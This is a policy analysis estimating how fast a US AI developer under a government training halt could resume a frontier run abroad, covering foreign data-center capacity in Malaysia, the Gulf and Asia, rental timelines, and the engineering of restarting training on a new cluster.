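Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the figure measures ownership rather than use, so it includes the chips these companies rent to AI developers.

These five companies presumably own very little of the capacity in China. If they own none of it, their 71 percent of the world total is 79 percent of the capacity outside China. If they also owned 79 percent of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China, about 570,000 would belong to others, such as local cloud companies, governments and universities. The real number is probably higher, because the five companies have built mostly in the United States. But some of the other owners, including CoreWeave,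 are also American.

The foreign sites where a training run could restart soonest are mostly ones where a US government order would take effect quickly, because they belong to large American cloud companies. These companies already host the developer's models, have accounts and security reviews in place, and can ask other customers to move to a different region. But they are also the easiest for the government to stop, since their headquarters, executives and most of their assets are in the United States. An independent foreign owner is harder to stop, but would have fewer chips and might never have worked with the developer before.

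This weakens the argument that stopping training at home is pointless because computing is available everywhere. It is less reassuring if the order names only the developer, because cloud companies could still rent computing to the developer's foreign subsidiary.

### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies have already trained AI models in countries where they have no headquarters or data centers of their own. US export controls keep most of Nvidia's best chips out of China, but for years they allowed Chinese customers to rent the same chips elsewhere. In April 2026, Epoch AI described this as generally permitted, with restrictions on particular uses and customers.

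The known cases are small by frontier standards. In the case Huang and Lin reported, engineers carried 80 terabytes to Malaysia in March 2025, where their employer had rented about 300 servers in a data center. At eight chips per server, that would be 2,400 chips. If they were H100s, they could do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, or 7 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Shanghai company INF Tech had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Jakarta, Indonesia. Those are equivalent to perhaps 5,700 H100s, and could do almost 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

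Larger companies have done the same. The Financial Times reported later that month that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's leading AI developers, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a paper by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms anywhere. The firm expects strict enforcement to widen the American lead in 2027 from six times to twelve. In this scenario the United States ends unregulated renting abroad, stops smuggling and withdraws permission to sell China the H200, a somewhat older Nvidia chip. If American capacity stayed about the same, doubling the lead would mean Chinese firms had lost half of their computing. Foreign rentals must account for part of that loss, but the forecast does not separate them from smuggled chips and H200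 sales.

This is good evidence that the practical obstacles to training abroad are manageable. The companies found data centers to rent, moved their data and managed distant clusters, mostly without owning anything at the site. It is weaker evidence about speed, because they didn't have to move before a government stopped them. American law allowed the rentals, and China's government had strong reasons to want the companies to succeed. An American developer under an order to halt would be asking a cloud company to help it do something the American government opposed.

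In November 2026 a US Commerce Department rule barred Chinese developers from renting computing abroad. This could empty some clusters in Southeast Asia, whose owners would then urgently want new tenants. These sites have already hosted training, so their networks are probably adequate. The same rule requires export licenses for several countries in the region, which may make owners reluctant to risk another dispute with Washington. If owners are still willing to rent, some of the world's most suitable vacant capacity might become available just as the United States is considering limits on its own developers.

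### How long it takes to find a cluster

The wait for chips depends mainly on who is using them now. Public contracts almost never show how long negotiations took, so most of the ranges below are estimates based on the steps involved. The ranges end when the developer gets access to the chips and exclude the time then needed to set them up and test them.

| Where the chips come from | What has to happen | Plausible wait |
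|---|---|---|
| A foreign site the developer already uses | It pauses or moves its own work there | 1 to 14 days |
| A cluster with another tenant | The owner moves the tenant, or somebody buys out the contract | 3 weeks to 4 months |
| New chips for a finished building | The supplier delivers them and the owner installs them | 1 to 6 months |
| A new building | Construction, power and then chips | Usually more than a year |

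The strongest published evidence is on new chips. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware and start earning money from it. By late 2025 the company had cut this to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI. Those times start at delivery. A developer that had not already ordered chips would first have to wait for them or persuade another buyer to give some up.

A developer can take over an occupied cluster quickly if the owner wants to leave it. xAI, for example, had used its Colossus 1 site for its own models before deciding to rent all of it to a competitor. The site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nine times what a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need to finish in 90 days. Anthropic's compute spending rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third, so a rich developer can evidently absorb a lot of new capacity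 within six months. But Colossus 1 is in Tennessee, and far fewer comparable sites are available abroad.

Money would help more with one run than with a whole program. A developer that offered twice the Colossus price would pay about $800 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand in October 2026, could easily afford that, and many tenants with 32,500 chips would consider selling their contracts at that price. For a whole program, renting 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the ordinary Colossus price would cost up to $85 billion a year. A company that could raise the money would still push up prices as it rented more chips, and would have to deal with many owners, any of whom might alert a government.

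The invented example in the first section allowed 40 days to find a cluster. That now looks plausible but optimistic for a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP on another tenant's chips, and two to three months would be a safer central guess. A run ten times as large would need about 325,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. Few existing sites outside the United States, if any, could supply that many in one block, so the timing of the larger run would depend on data centers still under construction.

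## New data centers in the Gulf and Asia

A developer that wanted to move one of the largest training runs abroad would depend on a few very large data centers, mostly in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. One in Malaysia is probably already big enough. Most of the others are unfinished or only planned.

### From megawatts to training days

Builders usually describe a data center by its power in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). IT power, the most that the computing equipment can draw, is a better measure of computing capacity than a site's total power, which includes cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI estimates that these add 20 to 50 percent.

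Stargate UAE, a data center under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI's use, will have 200 MW of IT power in its first phase. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that this phase will have the computing power of 253,000 H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days, so the site could finish one in 12 days. Depending on the chips installed, 200 MW might support 200,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the run could take 10 to 15 days.

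The table applies this calculation to several sites. The last column uses Vladimir Nesov's guess at the size of Anthropic's next large model. The Norwegian figures are Epoch AI data that Globaia (2026) republished.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, Norway | 42 MW | 51,000 | 58 days | 2.4 years |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | 253,000 | 12 days | 173 days |
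| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW | 584,000 | 5 days | 75 days |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 2 days | 30 days |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW planned | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 | 1.4 days | 22 days |

These are best cases, because they assume that a whole site works on one training run at 40 percent of its peak speed. Efficiency tends to fall as more chips train one model. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not fast links connect them.

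Even so, the Norwegian site, which is tiny by American standards, could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two months. A 100 MW data center with current chips could do it in a little over three weeks, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less computing than that. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes a 100 MW data center as "large, but no longer frontier-training scale", which may be true for the very largest runs.

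### Malaysia

The largest known foreign site is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts its capacity at 584,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 325,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, so on paper the site has more than enough capacity for one.

The October figure is a projection, however. In April 2026 four of the ten buildings still needed work, and Epoch AI assumed they would take six months to finish and reach full capacity. Without those four, the site has 282,000 H100-equivalents, which could still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days. DayOne, the operator, gives a combined 390 MW for its two Johor campuses on an undated web page, *Green Malaysia Data Center*. It had reported the same number in January, so the page may not include the newest buildings.

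Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips, and ownership would affect how quickly an American developer could get access to them. If the tenants are Chinese, the Commerce Department's November rule against renting to Chinese developers might force them to vacate part of the site.

OpenAI will soon have less need to look for space in Malaysia. *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed a multiyear contract with the Australian company Firmus for dedicated capacity at two planned data centers there. Once they open, OpenAI could make room for a relocated training run by pausing its own work at those sites, without waiting for another tenant to leave.

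Malaysia has approved far more data center capacity than it has running. In December 2024, data center projects there had agreements for up to 5.9 GW of electricity but were using 405 MW, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in June 2026 that Johor had enough generating capacity for the near term, but power lines and local distribution were becoming the main constraint.

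### The United Arab Emirates

Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned 5 GW campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati company led by the country's national security adviser, heads the project and probably owns the chips. In return for access to advanced American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centers in the United States. This deal would give the UAE good reason to cooperate if the U.S. government ordered a halt to a training run there.

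The first 200 MW were due before the end of 2026. On November 23, Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with no computing capacity in operation. A week earlier, Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026) cited an industry report's forecast that the site would open in the fourth quarter.

Epoch AI projects that the Abu Dhabi site will open in December, but its latest satellite image is a year old. That image showed two partly built structures, three to six months behind a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which was more than a year late. The Abu Dhabi buildings were going up faster, so December is plausible, but a delay of a few months wouldn't be surprising. The site may also open in stages, as at a 100 MW project in Ajman where the builder hands over 20 MW at a time.

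According to Al Bayan, the plan is then to add 250 MW every quarter. That would bring the site to 1 GW around the end of 2027, close to Epoch AI's median estimate of January 2028. By then it would have five times the power of the first phase but eight times the computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per megawatt.

Chip licenses may delay the data center more than construction does. Epoch AI notes that reported export agreements allow G42, Oracle or both to buy about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, a year's supply would just fill the first phase. Filling the rest with the same chips would take another seven years. To fill it with two years' allowances, if those were available in time, each chip would have to match nearly nine H100s. A limit on the number of chips therefore allows more computing power as chips improve, even if the agreement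 doesn't change.

### War damage in the Gulf

In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to the Reuters story *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

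Reuters' sources said the UAE would now probably spread the 5 GW across a network of data centers instead of putting it all on one campus. Officials were also considering air defenses, underground buildings and blast-resistant concrete. Work on the first phase was continuing, with some added protection, and G42 said the campus was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how the redesign would affect costs or completion dates.

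Spreading data centers across several sites would protect the country's total capacity but make it less useful for a single very large training run. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI forecast in a joint report that a leading training run could require more than 4 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. A single 5 GW campus could supply that, but five separate 1 GW sites could do so only if the developer could train across all of them at once. Spreading out the sites would hinder small experiments much less.

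Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war might affect the value of a typical 100 MW project in the UAE. Before the war, they valued it at about 3.5 percent more than the same project in the United States. With a six-month delay and higher building and insurance costs, it would be worth 1.7 percent less than the US project, and with a one-year delay and steeper cost increases, 7.8 percent less. These small differences suggest that investors would return if the fighting did not resume. The estimates don't include the risk of losing a training run to a missile, which would matter more to a developer with no other site.

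### Saudi Arabia and India

Saudi Arabia and India have announced larger projects but have built little of them. The Gulf figures in this table come from Al Bayan, Semafor and the Commerce Department, and the Indian figures come from The India Forum (2026) and Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update*. The first two columns count all data centers, including those for ordinary cloud services, so only part of that capacity runs AI chips.

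| | Running | Under construction | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 476 MW | 417 MW | 5 GW for the AI campus |
| Saudi Arabia | Less than 476 MW | 486 MW | 6 GW by 2034 from one company |
| India | 2.2 GW in 2025 | 322 MW | More than 8 GW |

The capacity counts don't all use the same rules. Stargate UAE alone should reach 1 GW, so the 417 MW under construction in the UAE can include only its early buildings. But in all three countries, the announced capacity is many times the capacity under construction.

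The Saudi total comes from Humain, an AI company owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 it signed a deal with Elon Musk's xAI for a 500 MW data center and announced plans with Nvidia and Amazon to put 150,000 chips in Riyadh (Fortune, 2025). If all of these chips were Nvidia's best at the time, they would equal about 380,000 H100-equivalents. Humain also plans a 6 GW campus in Riyadh. In May 2026, the construction database entry *Humain* (MEED Projects) listed no progress on the campus and a completion date of November 2029. That date looks very optimistic for the full 6 GW, given the timescales of other large sites.

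A smaller Saudi project is more relevant to a developer looking for space, because a site that opens without a long-standing tenant could be easier to rent than a larger one that is already full. Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, reported that the company DataVolt had broken ground on a 100 MW site meant entirely for foreign customers. DataVolt planned to finish by about October 2027, 13 months after the report.

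Google plans three sites near Visakhapatnam, India, with a combined capacity of 2.5 GW, more than all of India's data centers had in 2025. Google and its partner AdaniConneX expect to invest $15 billion there over five years, and Reliance Industries has proposed its own 1 GW campus, according to Business Today (2026). Meta has agreed to use 168 MW at Reliance's site in Jamnagar, with options for more, according to Blackridge Research's *Meta and Reliance Industries Strike Deal for 168 MW AI Data Center*. These sites would mainly help Google and Meta, which would already have contracts and staff there. Another developer would first have to persuade one of them to give up capacity.

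### Japan, South Korea and Europe

Japan and South Korea have the engineers and suppliers for large AI sites but struggle to connect them to power. A data center in Japan may wait up to ten years for a grid connection, according to Introl's *Japan's $28 Billion AI Data Center Boom Collides with 10-Year Power Wait*. Introl sells data center services, so its figure is weak evidence for a typical wait, but the figure is consistent with the completion dates builders give. The cloud company GMI Cloud expects to complete a gigawatt-scale site in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, only by 2030, according to an article on MEXC.

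South Korea had no large AI data center publicly known to be running when Phillips-Robins and colleagues published their Carnegie study in June 2026. That month, Baxtel's industry news page *Epoch Digital* reported plans for a 300 MW data center in Dangjin, south of Seoul, with construction permits and a power agreement already in place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a Korean project at that stage takes 40 months to get its first chips running, which would be October 2029 for Dangjin.

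Europe is no further along. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, its major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. More than a year after the European Commission announced a program to support large AI sites, the program had not led to any construction.

### Why power takes so long

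Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared ten countries by "time to power", the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. They found that time to power affects a data center's value more than electricity prices, taxes or building costs do. In their model, a one-year delay reduces the lifetime value of a 100 MW American site by $543 million, or about 5 percent. Doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million. Most of the spending on a data center goes to chips, which cost about the same everywhere and earn nothing until they have power.

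| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| UAE, before any war delay | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The estimates are uncertain, and they exclude early planning and the year or so that a 100 MW site then takes to reach full capacity. Timelines also vary widely between projects. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 MW running after 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100 MW site there.

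A developer that had just been ordered to stop training could not resume quickly by building a data center abroad, because even in the UAE it would typically wait almost two years for the first chips to run. It would have to relocate to a site that companies had already built for ordinary business, and a government can identify most of those sites before they open. If a site takes 22 months to go from approval to opening, one that opens before October 2028 should already have its approvals in December 2026.

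### A moving target

American sites are growing as well. Epoch AI reports that the largest data center in the world had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and estimates that the record has doubled every seven months. Colossus 2, in Memphis, had 1,475,000 by November 2026. Epoch AI also found that the record for power has doubled only every ten months, so each megawatt supports about 40 percent more computing every year.

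If the first phase of Stargate UAE opens on time, it will match the world's largest site of spring 2025. Whether the full 1 GW narrows the gap with the largest American sites depends on how quickly the United States builds. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of Epoch AI's analysis, projects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which the largest site returns to the growth trend. Extending that trend gives about 5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, two and a half times what Stargate UAE should have by then. A site planned to reach that size is already under construction in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028.

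Growth in foreign computing capacity can shorten relocation time even if the foreign share of world capacity does not rise. Suppose capacity triples in a year both in the United States and abroad. The foreign share stays the same, but if 2 percent of foreign chips are still free, the number of free chips triples. A developer that needs 32,500 H100-equivalents then has more places to look and more owners to bargain with. It is also more likely to have a contract at a suitable site already.

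The share will probably not rise much. In the copy of Epoch AI's data that Globaia published in September 2026, the total capacity of the tracked sites grows from about 14 million H100-equivalents that month to about 52 million in January 2028. Even if Stargate UAE reaches 2 million by then, it will have only 4 percent of the total.

For a company that wants to move everything, the share of its chips that foreign sites could hold matters more than the number, because the company's needs also grow. At the end of 2025, a third of OpenAI's chips would have roughly filled DayOne Nusajaya at what may be its current size. A year later, a third would be about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Stargate UAE will have when complete. A government worried that a company under a halt will train one more model should therefore watch the size of individual foreign sites, while a government worried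 about losing the company should watch the foreign share.

### President Trump's threat

The US government has begun to treat overseas data center construction as a loss. On November 20, 2026, President Trump said American tech companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centers in other countries, according to *U.S. tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. Hale had reported that month that Trump was looking to ban such construction. Eighteen months earlier, Trump had attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus, which his Commerce Department presented as a success for American technology.

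Google's plans in India look especially exposed to either measure, because Google is building there itself. The effect elsewhere would depend on whether the measure also covered renting, because G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, DayOne runs the Johor campuses, and Firmus will run OpenAI's Malaysian sites. If a tax applied only to American builders, developers might rent more from companies like these. American companies would then own less computing abroad, but a larger share of the computing there would belong to owners that the US government finds harder to command.

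### Projection to the end of 2028

This projection covers the largest single AI site outside the United States and China. The ranges are judgments based on the construction plans above.

| Date | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | Plausible range | Time for 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 580,000 | 280,000 to 580,000 | 76 days |
| December 2027 | 1 million | 600,000 to 2 million | 44 days |
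| December 2028 | 2 million | 1 million to 4 million | 22 days |

In the central estimate, Stargate UAE is about half complete at the end of 2027 and reaches 1 GW in mid-2028. That is roughly six months later than Epoch AI's median, to allow for the redesign and chip licenses. Reaching the top of the 2028 range would require the UAE to keep adding 250 MW a quarter at a single site, which is unlikely if it disperses the campus.

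New attacks in the Gulf would change the projection most. If they stopped work in Abu Dhabi for a year, the largest foreign site at the end of 2027 might still be the one in Johor, with about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Stricter chip licenses could have the same effect, because developers can't use a finished hall without chips. A tax on American builders would have less effect before 2029, since most sites that could open by then are already under way and foreign companies lead the largest of them.

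The last column also assumes that the largest runs do not grow. If they double every seven months, as the largest sites do, a run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP today would grow to about 5 × 10²⁷ at the end of 2027 and 16 × 10²⁷ a year later. At the central estimates, those two runs would take about five and eight months. Nesov recently cut the estimate for Anthropic's next model, which suggests slower growth.

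## Getting training to run on an unfamiliar cluster

Once a developer has access to a foreign cluster, getting training to run on it can take anywhere from a few days to a year, depending mainly on how much the new cluster resembles the old one. A developer that moves to another site of its usual cloud provider, with the same chips, can reuse nearly all of its software and settings. If the chips are the same but the operator is new, engineers have to adapt to a different network and unfamiliar tools. If the chips are from a different family, engineers also have to write new low-level code and check that its calculations are correct.

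### Preparing the machines

Engineers first need accounts on the cluster, connections to it, and the keys and passwords their programs rely on. The developer also has to decide whether the site is secure enough to hold its model weights, which is harder with smaller cloud companies. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 companies that rent out AI chips and gave only 19 a medal. Firmus, which will run OpenAI's Malaysian sites, got a silver. The review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote in September 2026 that such companies "have limited cybersecurity".

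A developer that badly wants capacity can still get through this stage quickly. When Anthropic announced its deal for SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in 2026, it expected access to more than 220,000 chips "within the month". It planned to use them to answer customers' requests, which, like training, requires having model weights at the site. The talks must have started before the announcement, and perhaps the security review did too.

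The next step is burn-in, in which the operator runs the machines at full load so that weak parts fail before the real job starts. RDP, a hardware vendor, recommends at least 72 hours for a production cluster and says large or liquid-cooled ones usually need five to seven days. The last 48 hours must be free of errors, so a late fault prolongs the test. A cluster that has been in use for months has already been through burn-in, and a quick check may be enough.

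Skipping burn-in on new machines loses more time than it saves. *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research paper on training a model on a new family of chips, reports that many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computation began. Some machines had probably been faulty from the start. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes going further and excluding any machine that has failed before, because repaired machines are more likely to fail again.

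The next step is to test the network. AMD, which makes AI chips, tells customers to get one machine working, copy its configuration to the others, and then test the links between them and finally the whole cluster. The cloud company Crusoe finishes by running real training jobs across several machines before it hands over a cluster. These tests have to find slow machines as well as broken ones. *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* (Yeruva, 2026) explains that a weak link can silently slow a machine. Other faults stop training without any error message, and *Mycroft* (2025) describes chips that sit idle until somebody notices.

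Storage has to supply training data and write checkpoints without leaving the chips idle. Saving the 14-terabyte training state of our trillion-parameter example every ten minutes takes a steady 23 gigabytes per second. Large sites can usually manage that, but engineers need to test it under load.

Each machine also needs a software image (a package containing the operating system, drivers and libraries), and the cluster needs a scheduler to assign jobs to machines. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which describes pretraining on 504 chips, identifies mismatched drivers and libraries as a persistent problem. A developer can bring its own image, but the operator often controls the drivers and the network software. Setting up the image and scheduler probably takes a few days for a team that has moved between operators before.

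### Dividing the model among the chips

Developers usually split a large model in several ways at once. They put different layers on different chips, divide the arithmetic within a layer among several chips, and run many copies of the model on different data. The best split depends on the network. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster in which a message between chips in different buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model in one building or part of a building, and only the less urgent exchanges between copies cross longer distances.

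A cluster with a different layout needs a new plan for splitting up the training work. The method in *COPUS* (2026) lists the possible splits, discards those that run out of memory, and times the rest in short trials. But *ByteCheckpoint* (2024), a paper on the system ByteDance uses to save and load its models, notes that results from small trials do not always carry over to full size, so engineers often stop and restart a large run in its early days to try other arrangements.

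A checkpoint usually doesn't fit a new plan, because it was split into the number of parts that suited the old cluster. Resharding divides it again for the new cluster. If eight chips saved a checkpoint and six will load it, each new chip needs one and a third of the old parts. The first takes all of part one and a third of part two, the second takes the rest of part two and two thirds of part three, and so on. The software has to divide the optimizer's running averages in the same way as the weights, because an average matched with the wrong weight would push that weight in a meaningless direction.

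Large developers routinely load checkpoints with the model split differently across chips. *ByteCheckpoint* reports 1,870 cases in six months, about ten a day, in which a pretraining run resumed with a different split, and another 13,080 in which a model passed from one stage of training to the next. *Orbax* (2026), which describes a similar tool, reports loading times of seconds for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A developer with such a tool needs hours at most for this step, even with a much larger model, while one without it could need days to convert the checkpoint.

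### Why small numerical differences matter

Once the cluster works, restarting training takes minutes. On 98,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues needed about 200 seconds to set up the connections and several minutes for the first training step, compared with roughly 20 seconds for a normal step.

Engineers then check that the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, continues as before. They can load a checkpoint from shortly before the run stopped at home and repeat steps for which the old cluster recorded the loss. If the new cluster uses the same data in the same order, the two loss curves should nearly match. At 20 seconds a step, repeating 1,000 steps takes about five and a half hours.

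The curves will not match exactly, because chips round their results. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258, and 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first and then 256 gives 258. A cluster that splits the model differently adds the same numbers in a different order, so it gets slightly different totals. Software does the most sensitive sums in 32 bits, which makes the differences much smaller.

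Random errors of this kind mostly cancel out. An error in the same direction at every step is more dangerous, because it accumulates in the optimizer's averages and each update builds on weights that earlier errors have already shifted. The newsletter Machine Learning at Scale describes an example from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models. With one 4-bit number format, a fast approximate method of division made RL training collapse after about a hundred steps, so a fifty-step test would have missed the problem. The same method did no harm with an 8-bit format.

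Faulty chips can also keep running but produce wrong numbers. In a Meta run on about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines with this fault, and each search took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

Some faults take much longer to appear. *SIGMA* reports an instability that appeared only after 25,000 steps, which would take almost six days at 20 seconds a step. But a flaw in the model's design and training settings caused it, and a relocated run uses settings that have already worked for weeks or months. If the run's loss curve goes wrong after the move, engineers can reasonably suspect the new cluster first. If the new cluster has the same kind of chip, one to three days of comparison seems enough to continue with some confidence.

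### Failures in large clusters

Training is often interrupted, even on a well-tested cluster. In the best-known example, Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that hardware caused 78 percent of the unexpected stops. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time training, because software restarted it automatically.

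Meta has since published figures for larger jobs. The table converts the failure rate for the 32,000-chip job into hours, assuming eight chips per server.

| Job | Chips | Time between unexpected stops | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | More than 90% |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta at the largest scale, restarting everything | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
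| The same, restarting only the affected part | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

Between the first two jobs, failures per server fell by about 40 percent. At the lower rate, a job on 100,000 chips would stop every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues found a failure every 18 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) separately estimates that if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure within half an hour. A full restart took up to ten minutes, so more than half of the training time was lost until Meta developed a way to restart only the failed copy of the model.

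Meta's second job was almost exactly the size needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Ordinary methods work well at that scale, and failures should take up only a few percent of the time once the cluster is stable. A run ten times as large would need restart software like Meta's, and adapting it to an unfamiliar network would be a separate project.

The early weeks are worse than these averages. In the first phase on Microsoft's new chips, jobs using about 1,440 chips typically failed after 2.7 hours. Llama 3's training ran only slightly longer between failures, but it used more than ten times as many chips. By July 2025, about three months after deployment, the team had kept a job running on 2,048 chips for more than 79 hours without stopping. The average time to recover from a failure had dropped from 2.5 hours to under 10 minutes.

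### Speed

A cluster can train stably and still be slow. The estimates in earlier sections are based on a run achieving 40 percent of its chips' peak speed, and a researcher quoted by The Information said most of xAI's competitors find it hard to do better than that. xAI reportedly achieved about 11 percent across about 500,000 chips. At that rate, a run planned to take 90 days at 40 percent would take about 11 months, though pauses between experiments may account for part of xAI's shortfall.

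The more chips a developer has, the less this matters. At 11 percent utilization, DayOne's Johor site could in theory still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 days instead of 5. A developer with a large enough cluster could skip most of the tuning and still finish before a slow government reacted, but a developer with 32,500 chips could not.

Training can also start before tuning is finished. A run that spends its first two weeks at half speed loses one week of progress.

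### The same chips at a new site

xAI's Colossus 1 is the most famous case of a fast start. In September 2024, Elon Musk said the company had brought 100,000 H100s online in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Training began 19 days after the first rack reached the floor, according to an Nvidia announcement carried by IT-Online. xAI had a head start on construction because it used a dormant industrial building (Data Center Frontier, *xAI's AI Factories*). It then doubled the site in about another 92 days.

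The 19-day figure is the relevant one for bring-up. It includes physically installing the machines, which a developer taking over a working cluster could skip. But it ends when training began, and xAI could have begun on a fraction of the chips, long before all 100,000 worked together at full speed. Both figures also come from companies that were advertising the achievement. They show that an expert team with the chip maker's help can go from an empty floor to some training in under three weeks, but not how long stable training at full size took.

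The haste caused problems later. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had trouble linking Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The site's network equipment was aging, and its chips were a mix of roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware, which xAI had installed as supply allowed. When all of them work on one model, the faster chips sit idle until the slower ones finish. Musk gave a simpler explanation, reported in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, that SpaceX rented the site out because it had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Both accounts can be true, but either way, a foreign site with hundreds of thousands of chips might have far fewer that suit one training run.

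Cursor's move to SpaceX's machines is closer to what a relocating developer would face, because an outside team had to work on another company's cluster. Cursor signed the agreement on April 19, 2026, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. On May 18, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced that "we're training a significantly larger model from scratch" together with SpaceX, and mentioned the capacity of Colossus 2. If that run had already started, training began within 29 days of the agreement.

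The wording could also describe a plan, and Digital Applied (2026) reads it that way. The two outside accounts also disagree about whether Cursor had already used Colossus 2 for reinforcement learning. Measured AI reports that it had, while Digital Applied places that work on Cursor's existing systems. Cursor's hosts were also unusually willing, since SpaceX announced in June that it was buying the company. Four weeks is therefore a plausible but uncertain estimate for a move to a host that wants to help.

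### A different family of chips

Most AI software relies on kernels, small programs that each carry out one calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, as fast as a particular chip allows. A kernel written for an Nvidia chip will not run on a Google or Huawei one. To switch chips, developers have to write new kernels or use the chip maker's, adapt the communication software, and then check whether the calculations are still correct.

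DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had great difficulty moving its training to Huawei's Ascend chips. After it released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged it to train the successor on them, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. DeepSeek could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model*, quoting The Register, describes months of failed attempts and attributes them to unstable chips, slow connections and immature software. The engineers had more success using the chips to answer requests (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

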